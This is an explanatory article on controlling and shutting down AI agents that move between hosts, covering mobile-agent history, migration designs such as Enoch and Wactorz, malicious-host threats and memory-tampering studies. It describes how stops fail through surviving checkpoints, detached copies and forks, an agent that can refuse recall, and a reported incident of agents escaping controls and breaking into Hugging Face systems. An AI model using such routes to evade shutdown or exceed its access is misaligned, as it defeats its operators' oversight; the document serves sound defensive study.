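# Control and shutdown of AI agents that carry their own state across hosts

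## What a portable agent is and what controlling one means

A portable agent is an AI agent whose identity, memory and code can be moved to another computer, where the agent can resume running. An AI agent is a program in which a model, today nearly always a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by sending messages, editing files or running commands. Someone who wants to stop ordinary software usually knows which machine it is on, but a portable agent may have moved since yesterday or be running on two machines at once. The people who control those machines may not be the people responsible for the agent. Researchers studied this problem in the 1990s under the name "mobile-agent security". It returned in 2025 and 2026 with assistants that keep their memory in files, which anyone with access can copy.

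If the machine, the model and the chat account can all change, something else has to stay fixed for the agent to count as the same one. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines the agent by its identity record, a private memory that includes unfinished work, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. Everything else is replaceable, including the language model and the harness (the program that passes text to the model and runs the tools it asks for). In the paper's test, an agent already in use moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, then from Slack to Telegram. It kept the same identity record, the same memory and all 22 of its past task records. Under this definition, sameness depends on records and authority, so an agent with a different model may write worse or act differently and still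 count as the same agent. The definition suits questions of control because it identifies what somebody has to get hold of in order to read, stop or change the agent. An agent's state is what it carries from one moment to the next, such as memory, pending tasks and settings.

A consultant might run a personal AI assistant on her laptop using OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to her files and to chat services such as WhatsApp. The assistant can answer her clients only while the laptop is open, so she rents a server and moves the assistant there. Following OpenClaw's *Migration guide*, she stops the gateway (the assistant's background program), packs the assistant's state into an archive, copies the archive to the server and starts the gateway there. The archive holds the settings, conversation history, chat logins, keys for the model provider and the text files in which the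 assistant keeps notes about her.

The host is the computer on which the agent is currently running, together with whoever controls that computer. Before the move, the host was the laptop and the consultant; now it is the server and the company that rents it out. The operator is the party that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does, and the user is the person or organisation it acts for. The consultant is both, but in a large firm the IT department might be the operator and the staff the users. The language model usually runs on machines belonging to another company, the model provider. The move didn't change the agent itself, but it gave the company renting out the server the means to read the agent, copy it or switch it off.

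### From Telescript to memory files

In 1990s usage, a mobile agent is a program that suspends itself, moves to another machine with its state and resumes there. The first system for building such agents was General Magic's Telescript, in 1994. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) illustrates their advantage with a user who wants to delete old files from a server. With ordinary remote calls, the user's computer requests a list of files and then sends a request to delete each one. Every request gets a reply, so deleting n files takes 2(n + 1) messages. A mobile agent needs only one message, to carry its procedure and state to the server, where it deletes the files. A Telescript agent moved by running a single instruction, "go". If the trip succeeded, its next instruction ran at the destination.

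*Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) defines strong mobility as moving a program's code together with its execution state, the record of exactly where the program had got to, so that it can carry on mid-task. Under weak mobility, the code moves, perhaps with some data, but the program has to start again on arrival. Aglets, a popular system that IBM Japan built on the Java language, used weak mobility. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, noted that an aglet kept the values of its variables when it moved but lost its place in the program. Programmers worked around this; for example, a sample aglet in *Anatomy of an Aglet* (Lange and Oshima, 1997) keeps a yes-or-no variable that it flips on arrival, so that the restarted code can tell it has already travelled.

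By 2000 one public list counted 72 mobile-agent systems. Two years later the field's main conference met for the last time. Carzaniga and colleagues, who had helped to found the subject, gave several reasons for the decline. Nobody found an application that needed mobile agents. An agent sent out to gather information grew with every stop, and could use more bandwidth than it saved. It was also hard to write an agent that made sensible decisions without asking its user. They considered security arguably the main reason. A host can alter the code or memory of an agent it runs, and they judged such attacks extremely difficult, if not impossible, to detect and prevent.

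Language models have removed one of these obstacles, since an agent can now make passable decisions by itself, but they have not solved the problem of the host. The reason for moving has also changed. White's agents travelled to be near the data, whereas the consultant's assistant moves because the consultant wants a machine that stays on. Other users move their assistants to leave a vendor. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* describes how to transfer an assistant's persona, memory and instructions to a different agent program, leaving its access keys behind unless the user asks for them.

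By the older definition, these agents are only weakly mobile. After a move, the harness opens a fresh session and the agent rebuilds its context from its files. Restarting disrupts it far less than it did an aglet, because the files are in plain language. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw puts some text files into the model's prompt at every turn, and that instructions in those files direct the agent to read others, such as its long-term memory. A model can usually work out from its predecessor's notes where things stood. Some parts of a session don't transfer, however. In *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026), engineers at the software company Earendil complain that model providers increasingly return parts of a session, such as the model's reasoning, as encrypted blocks that are useless anywhere else.

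### Inspecting, halting and correcting

"Control" covers separate powers that different parties may hold: inspecting an agent (reading its state and history), halting it (stopping it from acting), and correcting it (changing its future behaviour).

After the consultant's move, the rental company can halt the assistant by switching off the server. It can probably also inspect the assistant, since the notes are plain text on its disks, and by editing those notes it could "correct" the assistant in ways she would never approve. She can do all three as long as the company lets her log in. The model provider can refuse the assistant's requests, which stops its reasoning, but cannot access the files. If the provider has encrypted the reasoning, she can switch off her assistant but cannot read all of its history. Correcting an agent also requires finding it. Carzaniga and colleagues asked how anyone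 could update an agent running "in the wild" at an unknown location, and counted this among the reasons mobile agents were so hard to manage.

Halting an agent can also mean several different things. Pausing suspends its activity and leaves everything in place so it can continue. Ending a process removes the running program, but the state stays on disk, and for a portable agent the state is most of what matters. Zhao and Zhao deliberately killed a worker process while it was waiting for a model's reply. The checkpoint, a saved copy of state from which an agent can resume, was unharmed, and a new worker used it to finish the task. They built the system to survive accidental crashes, but the same property hinders anyone trying to get rid of the agent.

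Deleting an agent's state prevents a new process from resuming from it only if no other copies exist. Even the consultant's orderly move leaves four copies: the original directory on the laptop, the backup archive beside it, the same archive on the server, and the unpacked files the assistant now runs from.

Preventing a restart is a separate step. If her laptop runs Linux, the stop command keeps the gateway down until someone starts it again, but it does not disable startup at the next login or boot, according to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*. If she later reboots the laptop, the old assistant can come back with its old memory and logins while its copy is running on the server. To prevent this, she has to block the service in the operating system or uninstall it. Uninstalling the service removes the launcher but keeps the assistant's sessions and files. Deleting the OpenClaw command-line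 tool is not enough because the service may still be running afterwards, according to OpenClaw's *Uninstall*.

None of these acts necessarily stops work that the agent has already started. It may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled an action for tomorrow or launched a program that runs by itself. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) lists these cases and adds that stopping an agent could trigger further activity. Cutting off the model has a similar limitation. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the model produces no new output, but the program around it keeps running and may still carry out the model's earlier instructions. An effective stop may therefore require several companies to act at once.

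### Honest hosts and agents that accept a stop

Whether a stop order works depends on whether the host is honest and whether the agent accepts being stopped, and an operator often cannot check either remotely. An honest host runs the agent as delivered, carries out the operator's instructions and reports truthfully on both. A server that an intruder has taken over counts as dishonest, even if its owner means well. An agent accepts being stopped if neither its code nor its behaviour interferes. Even a simple agent can refuse. For example, an operator could recall an aglet from a remote machine, but Lange and Oshima document a method that the aglet's programmer could override to deny the request.

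When the host is honest and the agent accepts being stopped, the remaining problems are ordinary ones such as crashes, lost messages and forgotten laptops. Most product documentation is written for this situation.

An honest host can also stop an agent that resists being stopped, because the host controls the processor and can end the agent's process. In Telescript, for example, each agent carried a permit that could include a maximum lifetime in seconds. The agent could read its permit but not extend it, and the engine (the software on the host that ran the agents) destroyed any agent that went over the limit. However, an agent may leave, or start something elsewhere, before the host acts.

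An agent's willingness to be stopped helps very little if its host is dishonest. The host decides which messages reach the agent, and it can report a successful stop while a copy keeps running.

When the host is dishonest and the agent does not accept being stopped, the operator cannot rely on anything on that machine. The operator can then act only through things outside it that the agent needs to get anything done, such as accounts, model access and money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the same point in legal terms, arguing that revoking an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, so revocation does not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation. However, revocation works only if other people's services check whether a credential is still valid.

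### What a shutdown guarantee has to state

A testable shutdown guarantee specifies which instances will stop, how quickly, under which failures, and whose honesty the result depends on. Without these details, the claim "we can shut it down" is too vague to be true or false.

Telescript's permit does fairly well by this standard. It limits the agent that holds it and any agents that agent creates, since they can receive only capabilities it has itself. The permit gives the agent's allotted time in seconds. White's sample shopping agent spends at most 90 per cent of that time on its errand so that it has enough left to get home. The limit should hold even when the network is down, because the engine enforces it locally, without a message from the home host, the trusted machine where the agent started. But these limits work only if whoever runs the engine is honest.

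Modern promises tend to cover one part of control well and omit the others. OpenAI rewrote its emergency procedure after an incident in which its agents escaped their controls and broke into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule limits how long people may take to decide, but leaves open how quickly the pause takes effect and whether it reaches a copy on someone else's server. On the consultant's server, too, ordering a stop doesn't mean the agent has stopped. If she asks for a stop through the chat window, the reply "Scheduled Gateway stop" confirms only that the stop is scheduled, according to OpenClaw.

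A host's silence is poor evidence that the agent on it has ended. *Approaches to Fault-Tolerant and Transactional Mobile Agent Execution* (Pleisch and Schiper, 2004) notes that the internet sets no upper limit on delay, so any monitor will sometimes mistake a slow machine for a crashed one. Even a real crash may only interrupt the agent, since with suitable recovery software it resumes when the machine comes back. The usual protection against crashes also makes an agent harder to stop. Designers send replicas to several hosts so that one failure cannot block the work, and a stop order then has to reach every replica. The designers must also keep replicas from repeating an action, such as withdrawing the same money twice.

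Zhao and Zhao's rule for their own system is an example of a careful claim. At most one cooperating instance may hold the authority to continue as the agent, even if there are crashes, restarts and delayed replies. The rule concerns which copy may act, which is slightly different from shutdown, but it has the same parts as a shutdown claim except that it specifies no time. It assumes that the people who approve each move are trustworthy and that the services through which the agent acts enforce the rule. It does not cover a detached copy, meaning one that runs outside the operator's records with credentials it can use by itself. Zhao and Zhao write that an operator needs outside help against such a copy, for instance from services that refuse its requests or from whoever can revoke its credentials.

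## How an agent moves from one host to another

Moving an agent means copying its state to the new host and deciding which instance may continue. Copying is easy. Zhao and Zhao point out that if somebody copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies hold the same identifier. The copies also hold the same memories and may give the same answers about who they are, so comparing them will not show which one should answer the next email. Somebody has to decide, and both machines have to follow the decision.

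Zhao and Zhao distinguish migration, in which one instance takes over and the other loses its authority to act, from replication, in which the same checkpoint runs in two places at once. A fork creates a separate agent with its own identity and private memory. *Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a forking tool that copies an agent's code and gives the new agent a name and a mission, without copying the original's memories or credentials. Anyone trying to stop an agent needs to know which of these has happened. Migration should leave one running instance to find, while replication leaves at least two. A fork leaves a second agent under another name, and a shutdown order that names only the original may not cover it.

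### What Enoch packs

Zhao and Zhao implemented their design in Enoch, an open-source program for running personal agents. Enoch keeps the agent's body in a versioned repository, which can be public. The identity record, memory, settings, credentials and task queue stay in private storage, so copying the body alone does not copy the agent. The body and the private state can be moved separately, for example the code through an ordinary code-hosting service and the memory as an encrypted backup. Passwords don't have to be moved if the new host already stores them.

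An agent without a chat account still exists, but nobody can talk to it through chat. When Enoch rebuilds the agent's context after a move, it does not treat the old chat transcript as memory. Facts and promises from a conversation carry over only if Enoch has saved them, so the agent can lose anything it worked out in conversation that was not saved.

### The six phases of a move

Suppose the consultant's assistant ran on Enoch and she wanted to move it from her laptop to the rented server. The move would go through six phases:

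1. Quiesce and fence. The assistant on the laptop stops taking new work and finishes or cancels what it is doing. Enoch raises the fencing epoch, a number that goes up at each handover, and its components then reject work that carries the old number.
2. Checkpoint. Enoch saves the identity record, the code version, the memory, the unfinished tasks and its place in each message feed. The checkpoint can refer to a password without containing it.
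3. Validate. Before changing anything on the server, Enoch compares each file with its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents). It also checks that it supports the file formats and that the server can do what the agent requires.
4. Bind. Enoch connects the agent to the model provider, chat accounts and credentials available on the server.
5. Rehydrate. Enoch installs the memory and the tasks, and starts no work while any part of the checkpoint is missing.
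6. Verify and resume. Enoch runs its health checks, takes a new and higher epoch number, and continues the same tasks.

The last phase must also handle actions whose outcome is unknown. For example, the laptop may have sent an invoice but stopped before receiving confirmation. Enoch records each outside action under a unique key before attempting it. If the mail service can look up whether the invoice was sent, or can detect a repeated key, Enoch can check or retry without risking a duplicate. If the service can do neither, Enoch must not retry, since that might send the invoice twice.

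Zhao and Zhao also list six invariants, conditions that a valid migration has to satisfy:

- The agent keeps its identity record and a traceable history.
- Its memory and unfinished work continue from where they were, with no silent reset.
- The new host runs the same version of the agent's code.
- At most one cooperating instance has the authority to act.
- Any ability that the agent gains or loses through its new surroundings is visible.
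- Names belonging to the surroundings, such as that of the model or the chat account, do not replace the agent's own.

An inspector can check the conditions on identity, memory and code by comparing the agent before and after the move. An operator may still change the code or the identity record during a move, but the change needs its own authorisation, so nobody can pass it off as part of the transport. The condition about names matters because a freshly started agent, when asked who it is, may answer with the name of the model or the bot account, and a user could reasonably conclude that the wrong agent had arrived.

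### When a move fails halfway

If the installation on the server fails before the agent becomes active there, Enoch must restore the files it changed or leave the agent inactive. The agent doesn't restart automatically on the laptop. Enoch can lift the fence on the laptop only after the operator confirms that no instance is active on the server. Once the server has taken over, the laptop must stay fenced even if it reconnects.

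The laptop and the server do not share a lock. The exported package includes the laptop's epoch number, and the server must use a higher one. If the package records 9 and the server's own last number was 4, the server's next number is at least 10. But Enoch does not query the server before it lifts the fence on the laptop. It relies on what the operator reports about the server, and if that is wrong, two instances can be active at once.

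He and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, propose a stricter handover. A shared directory records who may write to an agent's official state. It removes the old writer's authority before activating the new one, deliberately leaving a gap in which no writer is authorised, so a crash in the gap cannot leave two authorised writers. An operator can cancel the move before the gap. After that, the procedure only allows retrying the same destination or choosing a different one. He and Yu used a program to check every sequence of up to seven steps in a simplified model of the system, about 2.8 million states, and found no violation of their rules. They did not test how real databases behave in a crash. The scheme also requires every party to use the same directory.

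The gap is a convenient time to stop the agent because the old instance has lost its authority and the new one has not yet received any. The operator can prevent the official agent from continuing by not activating the new instance, although the files still exist on both machines.

### What the Enoch experiments tested

When Zhao and Zhao moved an agent between a laptop and a desktop, Enoch verified 76 files on the way out and 77 on the way back, and the fence remained in effect on the machine the agent had left. The epoch number rose from 8 to 14 over the successive exports, activations and restarts. The change from Codex to Claude Code also changed the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5, and twelve test replies recorded the new model's name. The agent had no unfinished task during these moves, so they did not test interrupted work.

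Zhao and Zhao moved a small, made-up task from a laptop to a desktop between its two stages. On the laptop, a model put four records into a standard form, and the program saved the result and paused. The desktop imported nine files, checked the saved result against its hash, and resumed the task by adding up two categories. In a replay without live model calls, Enoch rejected the task when the saved result was missing or corrupt.

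In a larger study, agents moved from Codex to Muse, another AI assistant, and back. Each agent had a new identity, three numbers to add, a multiplier and a marker to remember. Codex did the addition, then Enoch paused the task and exported the agent. Muse did the multiplication, and the program stored a second marker. After the return trip, Codex had to recall both markers and the final result. Each of the five round trips had a matched control, in which an agent with the same sums paused and resumed on one machine without being exported. All ten runs succeeded at the first attempt, as did one qualifying trip beforehand. Zhao and Zhao did not count an earlier pilot, which had needed repairs by the operator.

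The task also worked in the controls, where the agent did not move, so a failure on a trip would have suggested a problem with the migration. All five trips succeeded, but five is a small sample. If one trip in ten failed, all five would still succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Muse's recall of an agent's identity is weaker evidence than the checks on the files, because a person relayed the requests to Muse and all the trips shared one Muse conversation.

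On one further trip, Zhao and Zhao deliberately killed the worker on the Muse side. Its replacement sent a new request with a new one-time code. When a late reply meant for the killed worker arrived with the old code, Enoch rejected it, and the task finished once, according to the records. Zhao and Zhao did not interrupt an outside action, such as sending a message, where a retry could do real damage. They also did not show that Enoch recovers from every crash during an import, although its normal controls will not activate an incomplete import.

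They also ran no trial with a detached copy, which their rule does not cover. Enoch's epoch numbers work only with software that checks them, and Zhao and Zhao do not assume that Slack or Telegram does. Suppose the consultant had made a plain copy of her assistant before the move, including a working Telegram login. That copy could keep answering her clients, regardless of Enoch's current epoch number, until somebody revoked the login.

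### Wactorz: every move through one machine

Wactorz (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) runs small agents in homes, laboratories and factories, such as one that counts the people a camera sees. A language model writes the agent's program on request, and the agent may then run for months on a cheap computer beside the sensor. One machine, called main, sends commands to the others, called nodes. Every move goes through main, even when an agent travels between two nodes.

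To move an agent, the operator types a command with the agent's name and destination. Wactorz stops the agent first, so that anything it writes while shutting down is included in the move. Wactorz sends the state as text and sends larger items, such as tables of numbers, separately in pieces. It checks each of these items against its hash on arrival. The source keeps its copy until the destination has started the agent and confirmed that it is running. If no confirmation arrives, Wactorz orders the destination to drop the agent and restarts it on the source.

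By default, an agent can take at most 8 MiB of state and 64 MiB of larger items. That is enough for a counter, but a few years of attachments could put the consultant's assistant over the limit. An open camera connection also blocks a move, because Wactorz can neither save it nor rebuild it elsewhere. The operator can force the move, but Wactorz then leaves the item behind and reports which item it left.

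When an agent leaves a node, Wactorz restarts it from main's own copy of the program and ignores any code the node sends back, so a node that has altered the program cannot pass the altered version on. The node could still change the agent's data, such as the counter's total, because a matching hash shows only that the data arrived as the node sent it. Some saved data can run code when a program opens it. Main may send such data to a node but never accepts it back.

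When a move fails, Wactorz risks running two copies of the agent, while Enoch risks leaving it idle. Suppose the destination starts the agent, then loses its network connection before confirming. Wactorz restarts the agent at the source, but the order to drop the other copy cannot arrive until the connection returns, so both could run for a while. With Enoch, the source would stay fenced until the operator had established that nothing was active at the destination, and the agent might do no work for hours. A second copy is harmless and idleness is a nuisance if the agent switches on a lamp, but hours of idleness are much the better outcome if it pays invoices.

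There is less evidence for Wactorz than for Enoch. Kasnesis and colleagues recorded one unedited demonstration, in which a person-counting agent moved from a laptop to a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, and continued counting from its saved total. The demonstration took under four minutes and cost $0.13 in model usage. They report no systematic measurements.

### Export files

Moving an agent with an export file involves no handover between hosts. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, documents one such file format in *AgentFile (.af)*. The file holds the agent's instructions, complete message history, editable memory, tool source code and model name. Letta blanks out secrets on export, and the format does not yet cover archival memory, which holds the agent's longer-term records. Importing the file creates an agent on the new server, but no step in the procedure stops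 the old one. Making copies is part of the format's purpose. In the format's public repository, *Agent File (.af)*, Letta invites people to publish agents they have trained so that others can run them.

elizaOS, an open-source system for building agents, encrypts its exports with a password. elizaOS's *Agent Export & Import* explains that the archive includes memories, relationships and pending tasks, but no secrets and no plugin code. A user can import the same archive many times. Each import creates an independent agent, already enabled, with new identifiers throughout. An operator who searches for copies by the original's identifier would miss them all, although they share its memories and have the same tasks waiting.

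The missing credentials are the main limit on what such copies can do. An imported agent can remember a client and have an email to send her, but it cannot send anything until someone gives it access to a mail account. Whoever supplies that access in effect approves the copy. OpenClaw's migration procedure has no such limit, because the archive includes the API keys and chat logins. Its checklist has the user confirm that the chat services still work without a new login.

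Whether an agent's credentials move with it can depend more on where they are stored than on the official policy on secrets. Docker's *Move a sandbox* describes moving a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can work, between a user's computer and the cloud. Docker does not transfer the secrets it manages. But if an agent has signed in to a service from inside the sandbox, its login may be stored there as an ordinary file, which Docker copies with everything else. Docker tells users to remove such logins before a move.

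Letta also offers a managed move, which it calls teleportation. According to Letta's *Teleportation*, the agent's state must already be in Letta's cloud. The cloud service checks that the old and new computers are online and sends the old one a request to release the conversation. The old computer finishes its current tool call, stops taking new work for that conversation and returns anything still pending. The cloud service then starts the conversation on the new computer. If a step fails, the conversation stays on the old computer.

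### Who can inspect, refuse or stop a move

The designs differ most in who must approve a move and what happens to the original agent. In all of them, the language model can stay with its provider, and at most the model's name or settings move with the agent.

| Design | What travels | What stays behind | Who can approve | The original afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Zhao's Enoch | Identity, memory, tasks, chosen work files | Model session, chat session, often credentials | The operator | Fenced unless the operator cancels the move |
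| Kasnesis and colleagues' Wactorz | State, plus program and trained models from main | Open connections, access to language models | Whoever can give main commands | Stopped; copy kept until the destination confirms |
| Letta's teleportation | Memory, messages, pending approvals, permission mode | Credentials, working files, running programs | The user, subject to checks by Letta's cloud | Takes no new work for that conversation |
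| Letta's Agent File | Instructions, memory, messages, tool code | Secrets, archival memory | Whoever can export, then whoever imports | Unaffected |
| elizaOS export | Memories, relationships, tasks | Secrets, plugin code | Whoever can export, then whoever has the file and password | Unaffected |
| Docker sandbox | Files in the sandbox, including saved logins | Running programs, managed secrets, attached folders | The user | Kept, and possibly still running after a move out of the cloud |
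| OpenClaw archive | Settings, memory, sessions, credentials | Running program | Whoever can read the files | Stopped by hand |

The best time for an operator to inspect an Enoch agent is between the checkpoint and the activation, when the agent is paused and its state is in one package with versions and hashes. An operator can similarly inspect a Wactorz agent's state while it passes through main. With Letta, the operator doesn't have to wait for a move. Letta's *MemFS* describes a memory store that records every saved edit in a version history. Letta hosts this history for cloud agents, so an operator can read it without going through the computer running the agent. Edits not yet saved to the history exist only on that computer.

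Systems differ in who can refuse a move. In Zhao and Zhao, a human custodian decides whether to deploy an agent and release its secrets, unless the custodian deliberately delegates that decision. The agent may help with the checkpoint and the health checks. In Wactorz, whoever controls main can refuse any move, and a node acts only on signed commands. An intruder who took over main would gain the same power over every agent in the system. In Letta, a user can tell the agent to continue elsewhere, and the agent moves itself. It can go only to a cloud sandbox or a computer that somebody has already connected, and only the user can bring it back to the local machine. The company running the cloud service is well placed to block a move, because its service has to start the conversation on the new host.

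Stopping an agent during a move is simplest in designs that already stop it as part of the move. In Enoch, the operator can leave the source fenced and never activate the destination. If a move fails in Wactorz, the system restarts the agent at the source, so the operator needs a separate command to end it. Docker stops a local sandbox while copying it to the cloud. When copying a cloud sandbox to a local machine, Docker only tries to stop the original, which may still be running when the move finishes. Docker tells users to check the list of cloud sandboxes afterwards.

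Approving a move also means approving the rules at the destination. Letta carries over the permission mode and any pending tool requests, so an action that needed the user's consent on the laptop still needs it in the cloud. Docker does not carry over network rules that the user added locally. If those rules restricted which web addresses the agent could reach or what kinds of request it could make, Docker warns that they will not apply in the cloud and waits for the user to confirm. With the "--force" option, Docker still shows the warning but proceeds without waiting for confirmation.

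## What a host can do to an agent it runs

An agent's code and memory are only data until a computer reads them and carries out the instructions. Whoever controls that computer decides which instructions it carries out, in what order and with what inputs. A malicious host is one that uses this control to read, alter or copy the agent, or to run it incorrectly, against the operator's wishes.

*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) calls an agent "essentially passive" and concludes that nothing can ensure that a host runs it as its author intended. Senders usually can't check the result either, because they send agents to get answers they don't already have.

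### Four classes of threat

In their NIST guide, Jansen and Karygiannis sorted the threats from a host into masquerade, denial of service, eavesdropping and alteration.

A host masquerades when it pretends to be another host, such as a trusted third party, so that agents come to it and hand over what they carry.

A host can deny service to an agent by ignoring its requests, delaying an urgent job such as a stock-market order, or never running its code. It can also give the agent new work faster than the agent can finish the old. The guide's list includes ending an agent without notifying anyone. This is an attack if the agent was doing its job, but the same action would prevent theft if the agent was emptying someone's bank account.

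A host can learn more about an agent than someone tapping a network line could, because it can watch every instruction the agent executes and read all the unencrypted data the agent brings or produces. The agent's contacts can also reveal information about its owner. If an agent exchanges messages with a travel agency, its owner will probably be away soon, and Jansen and Karygiannis imagined a host's administrators sharing that information with burglars.

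A host can alter the agent's code, state or messages, for instance by changing "sell" to "buy". If the author has signed the code, the next host can detect a change to it. State is harder to protect because it is supposed to change along the way, and in 1999 there was no general method for detecting malicious changes to it. If nobody notices a change at once, it may be impossible to work out later which host made it.

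The guide treats copying separately, as something an eavesdropper might do to an agent in transit. The eavesdropper could capture an agent carrying a purchase order and run it several times, so that the owner buys the same goods repeatedly. A host can do this more easily than an eavesdropper, since it receives the whole agent in working order. A 2003 survey by Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, lists two more host attacks from earlier work by Fritz Hohl. A host can execute an agent again, perhaps with different inputs, and keep whichever result suits it. It can also give false answers to system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as asking for the time.

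NIST withdrew the guide on 1 August 2018, saying that current technology was significantly more complex than the environment the guide described. That is a good reason not to use it as a security manual. Its four classes are less dated because they follow from the host executing the agent, which is as true of OpenClaw as it was of Aglets.

### The altered air fare

Farmer and colleagues illustrated the problem with an agent that shops for a flight. A customer sends it to United Airlines' server, where it looks up fares and stores the results. It then moves to American Airlines' server, looks up fares there, compares the two airlines' fares and books the cheaper flight.

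Suppose United offers $300 and American $340. When the agent arrives at American, the $300 is stored in the memory of American's computer. American can change it to $360, and the agent will compare $360 with $340 and book with American. The agent has followed its instructions, and the customer receives a plausible answer. American could instead make the agent's program jump to the branch that books with American.

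Reading the number can be enough. If American had been going to offer $250, it can see that $299 will win.

The first airline can cheat as well. In a second version of the example, United knows that its competitor is cheaper, so it changes the number of seats the agent will request from two to 100. The agent then reserves 100 of American's cheap seats. American believes the flight is full, and later customers have to fly with United.

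Farmer and colleagues recommended cryptographically sealing the parts of an agent that should never change, such as the number of seats. Fares are harder to protect, because the agent must read them to compare them, and American can read anything the agent can read on American's server. They advised comparing fares somewhere neutral, such as on the customer's own computer or a travel agency's. They also warned that "someone will peek" at the card number or key an agent would have to carry in order to pay, so they expected such agents to make reservations rather than purchases.

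Following this advice loses some of the benefit of sending an agent out. Jansen and Karygiannis similarly suggested that an agent might stay on its home host for its most sensitive transactions.

### What the sender can and cannot secure

Farmer and colleagues judged which of the security goals proposed for mobile agents could be met when the hosts belong to strangers or competitors.

| Verdict in 1996 | Goal |
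|---|---|
| Easy | Identify the agent's author and sender |
| Easy | Detect changes to the agent's code |
| Easy | Keep the agent private while it travels between two cooperating hosts |
| Easy | Let a host decide which of its resources the agent may use |
| Possible with new methods | Write agents in a language that limits the harm they can do |
| Possible with new methods | Give an agent more authority in some situations than in others |
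| Possible with new methods | Test whether an agent's state is safe before running it |
| Possible with new methods | Control which hosts may act on the agent's behalf |
| Impossible | Confirm that nobody has tampered with the host's software |
| Impossible | Make a host run the agent correctly, run it to the end, or send it on as asked |
| Impossible | Hide from the host any code or data that the agent needs there |
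| Impossible | Let the agent carry a key that it can use on an untrusted host |
| Impossible | Keep messages between agents secret from the hosts they run on |
| Impossible | Tell an agent from its clone |

Most of the achievable goals protect a host from agents, or protect an agent from third parties. Nearly all of the impossible goals require a host to behave well when nobody can force it to.

A host can clone an agent it runs. An agent on untrusted hosts cannot keep a secret key, so it has nothing that a copy would lack. The signed parts are identical in the original and the copy, and a host could have changed the unsigned parts of either. A host can therefore shut down one instance and keep another, and nothing in the remaining instance will show whether it is the original.

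Farmer and colleagues used "impossible" to describe the general case. They allowed that a single large organisation, such as the US Department of Defense, might control its hosts well enough for them to trust one another. They also noted that a sender with some assurance about a host's hardware and operating system can make sure the right program is running. Trusted hardware is an attempt to provide that assurance on other people's machines.

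### The host of a language-model agent

Agents in the 1990s carried their decision-making code from host to host. Today an agent's language model usually runs on the provider's machines, where the host cannot alter it, but the host can still alter everything the model receives.

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs each agent as an ordinary operating system process. A program on the local computer keeps the agent's conversation history, combines it with the agent's instructions and the latest tool results, and sends the whole text to the model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each request must include everything the model needs to know. Anyone who controls the computer can delete an instruction from that text, add one, or change the record of what happened an hour ago. The model's reply comes back to the same local program, so a malicious host can also ignore the reply and do something else.

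The assistant learns about the outside world through tools that run on the consultant's rented server, so the host can show it an empty inbox when it checks for new messages, or give it the wrong date. A time limit enforced on the host therefore depends on the host's clock. If the consultant has told the assistant to stop work on Friday, a host that keeps reporting Thursday can keep it working indefinitely.

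The host can also edit the agent's memory. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) maps the files that make up an OpenClaw agent. Some describe its persona, its rules and its owner, one holds facts it has learned, and a folder holds its skills. These are ordinary files that the host can change with a text editor. Skills may include scripts that run directly on the machine without the model reading them, so the host can change what the agent does by editing a script, without changing the agent's prompt.

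A host can just as easily read and copy an agent's files. In February 2026 the cybercrime-intelligence company Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied an OpenClaw user's settings, access token, private key, persona file and memory files from an infected computer. The malware was searching the disk for folders and file types that often contain secrets, and the company said it had found the agent's files inadvertently (The Hacker News, 2026). The private key could let the thief sign messages as the victim's device. A company that rents out the computer an agent runs on could make the same copy without malware.

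Current agent software mostly guards against threats that reach the host through the agent, such as a web page that tricks the agent into leaking a password. *Agentao* (2026) describes one such program, which applies rules to an agent's use of tools. The design treats the host application as trusted and offers no defence if an attacker has fully compromised the host system. That is reasonable for an assistant on its owner's laptop, but it leaves the assistant unprotected from the host when it moves to somebody else's machine.

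### How far corrupted memory changes an agent

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested whether corrupting an agent's memory changes its decisions. They gave six language models invented work scenarios and compared what an agent decided with a clean memory and with a corrupted one. In one condition, they wrote the corrupted memory directly, as a host could. They counted only questions on which the agent had behaved properly both with no memory and with a clean one, to avoid blaming the corruption for mistakes the agent was already making.

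When the agent chose from a list of actions, the corrupted memory led it to make the undesirable choice in 20.4 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and 90.6 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the agent described its action in its own words, the rate ranged from 48.2 to 95.8 per cent.

A host can also mislead an agent just by choosing which of its genuine memories to keep. In another condition, Pan and colleagues drew the same number of experiences each time from one pool of genuine ones, changing only the selection. Agents given a misleading selection made the undesirable choice in 52.4 to 84.3 per cent of the multiple-choice cases. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, agents kept to the proper behaviour 96.2 per cent of the time when their memory drew on the whole pool, and 28.8 per cent when it drew on the misleading selection. This tampering is difficult to catch because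 every remaining memory is authentic.

Pan and colleagues also tried five defences on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Against directly written memories, the best of them barely reduced the rate, from 31.7 to 30.3 per cent.

These percentages measure how easily memory can steer an agent in scenarios built to test that, not how often hosts tamper with agents. Other tests have found much smaller effects. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, put false information into agents' memories before a technical quiz, and only 82 of 1,064 answers changed. The effect may be smaller because a model has usually learned textbook facts in training and can disregard a note that contradicts them, whereas it has no independent knowledge of what a particular client agreed to last week. The effect also varies by model. For Phi3-14B, a small model, 34 per cent of the cybersecurity answers changed.

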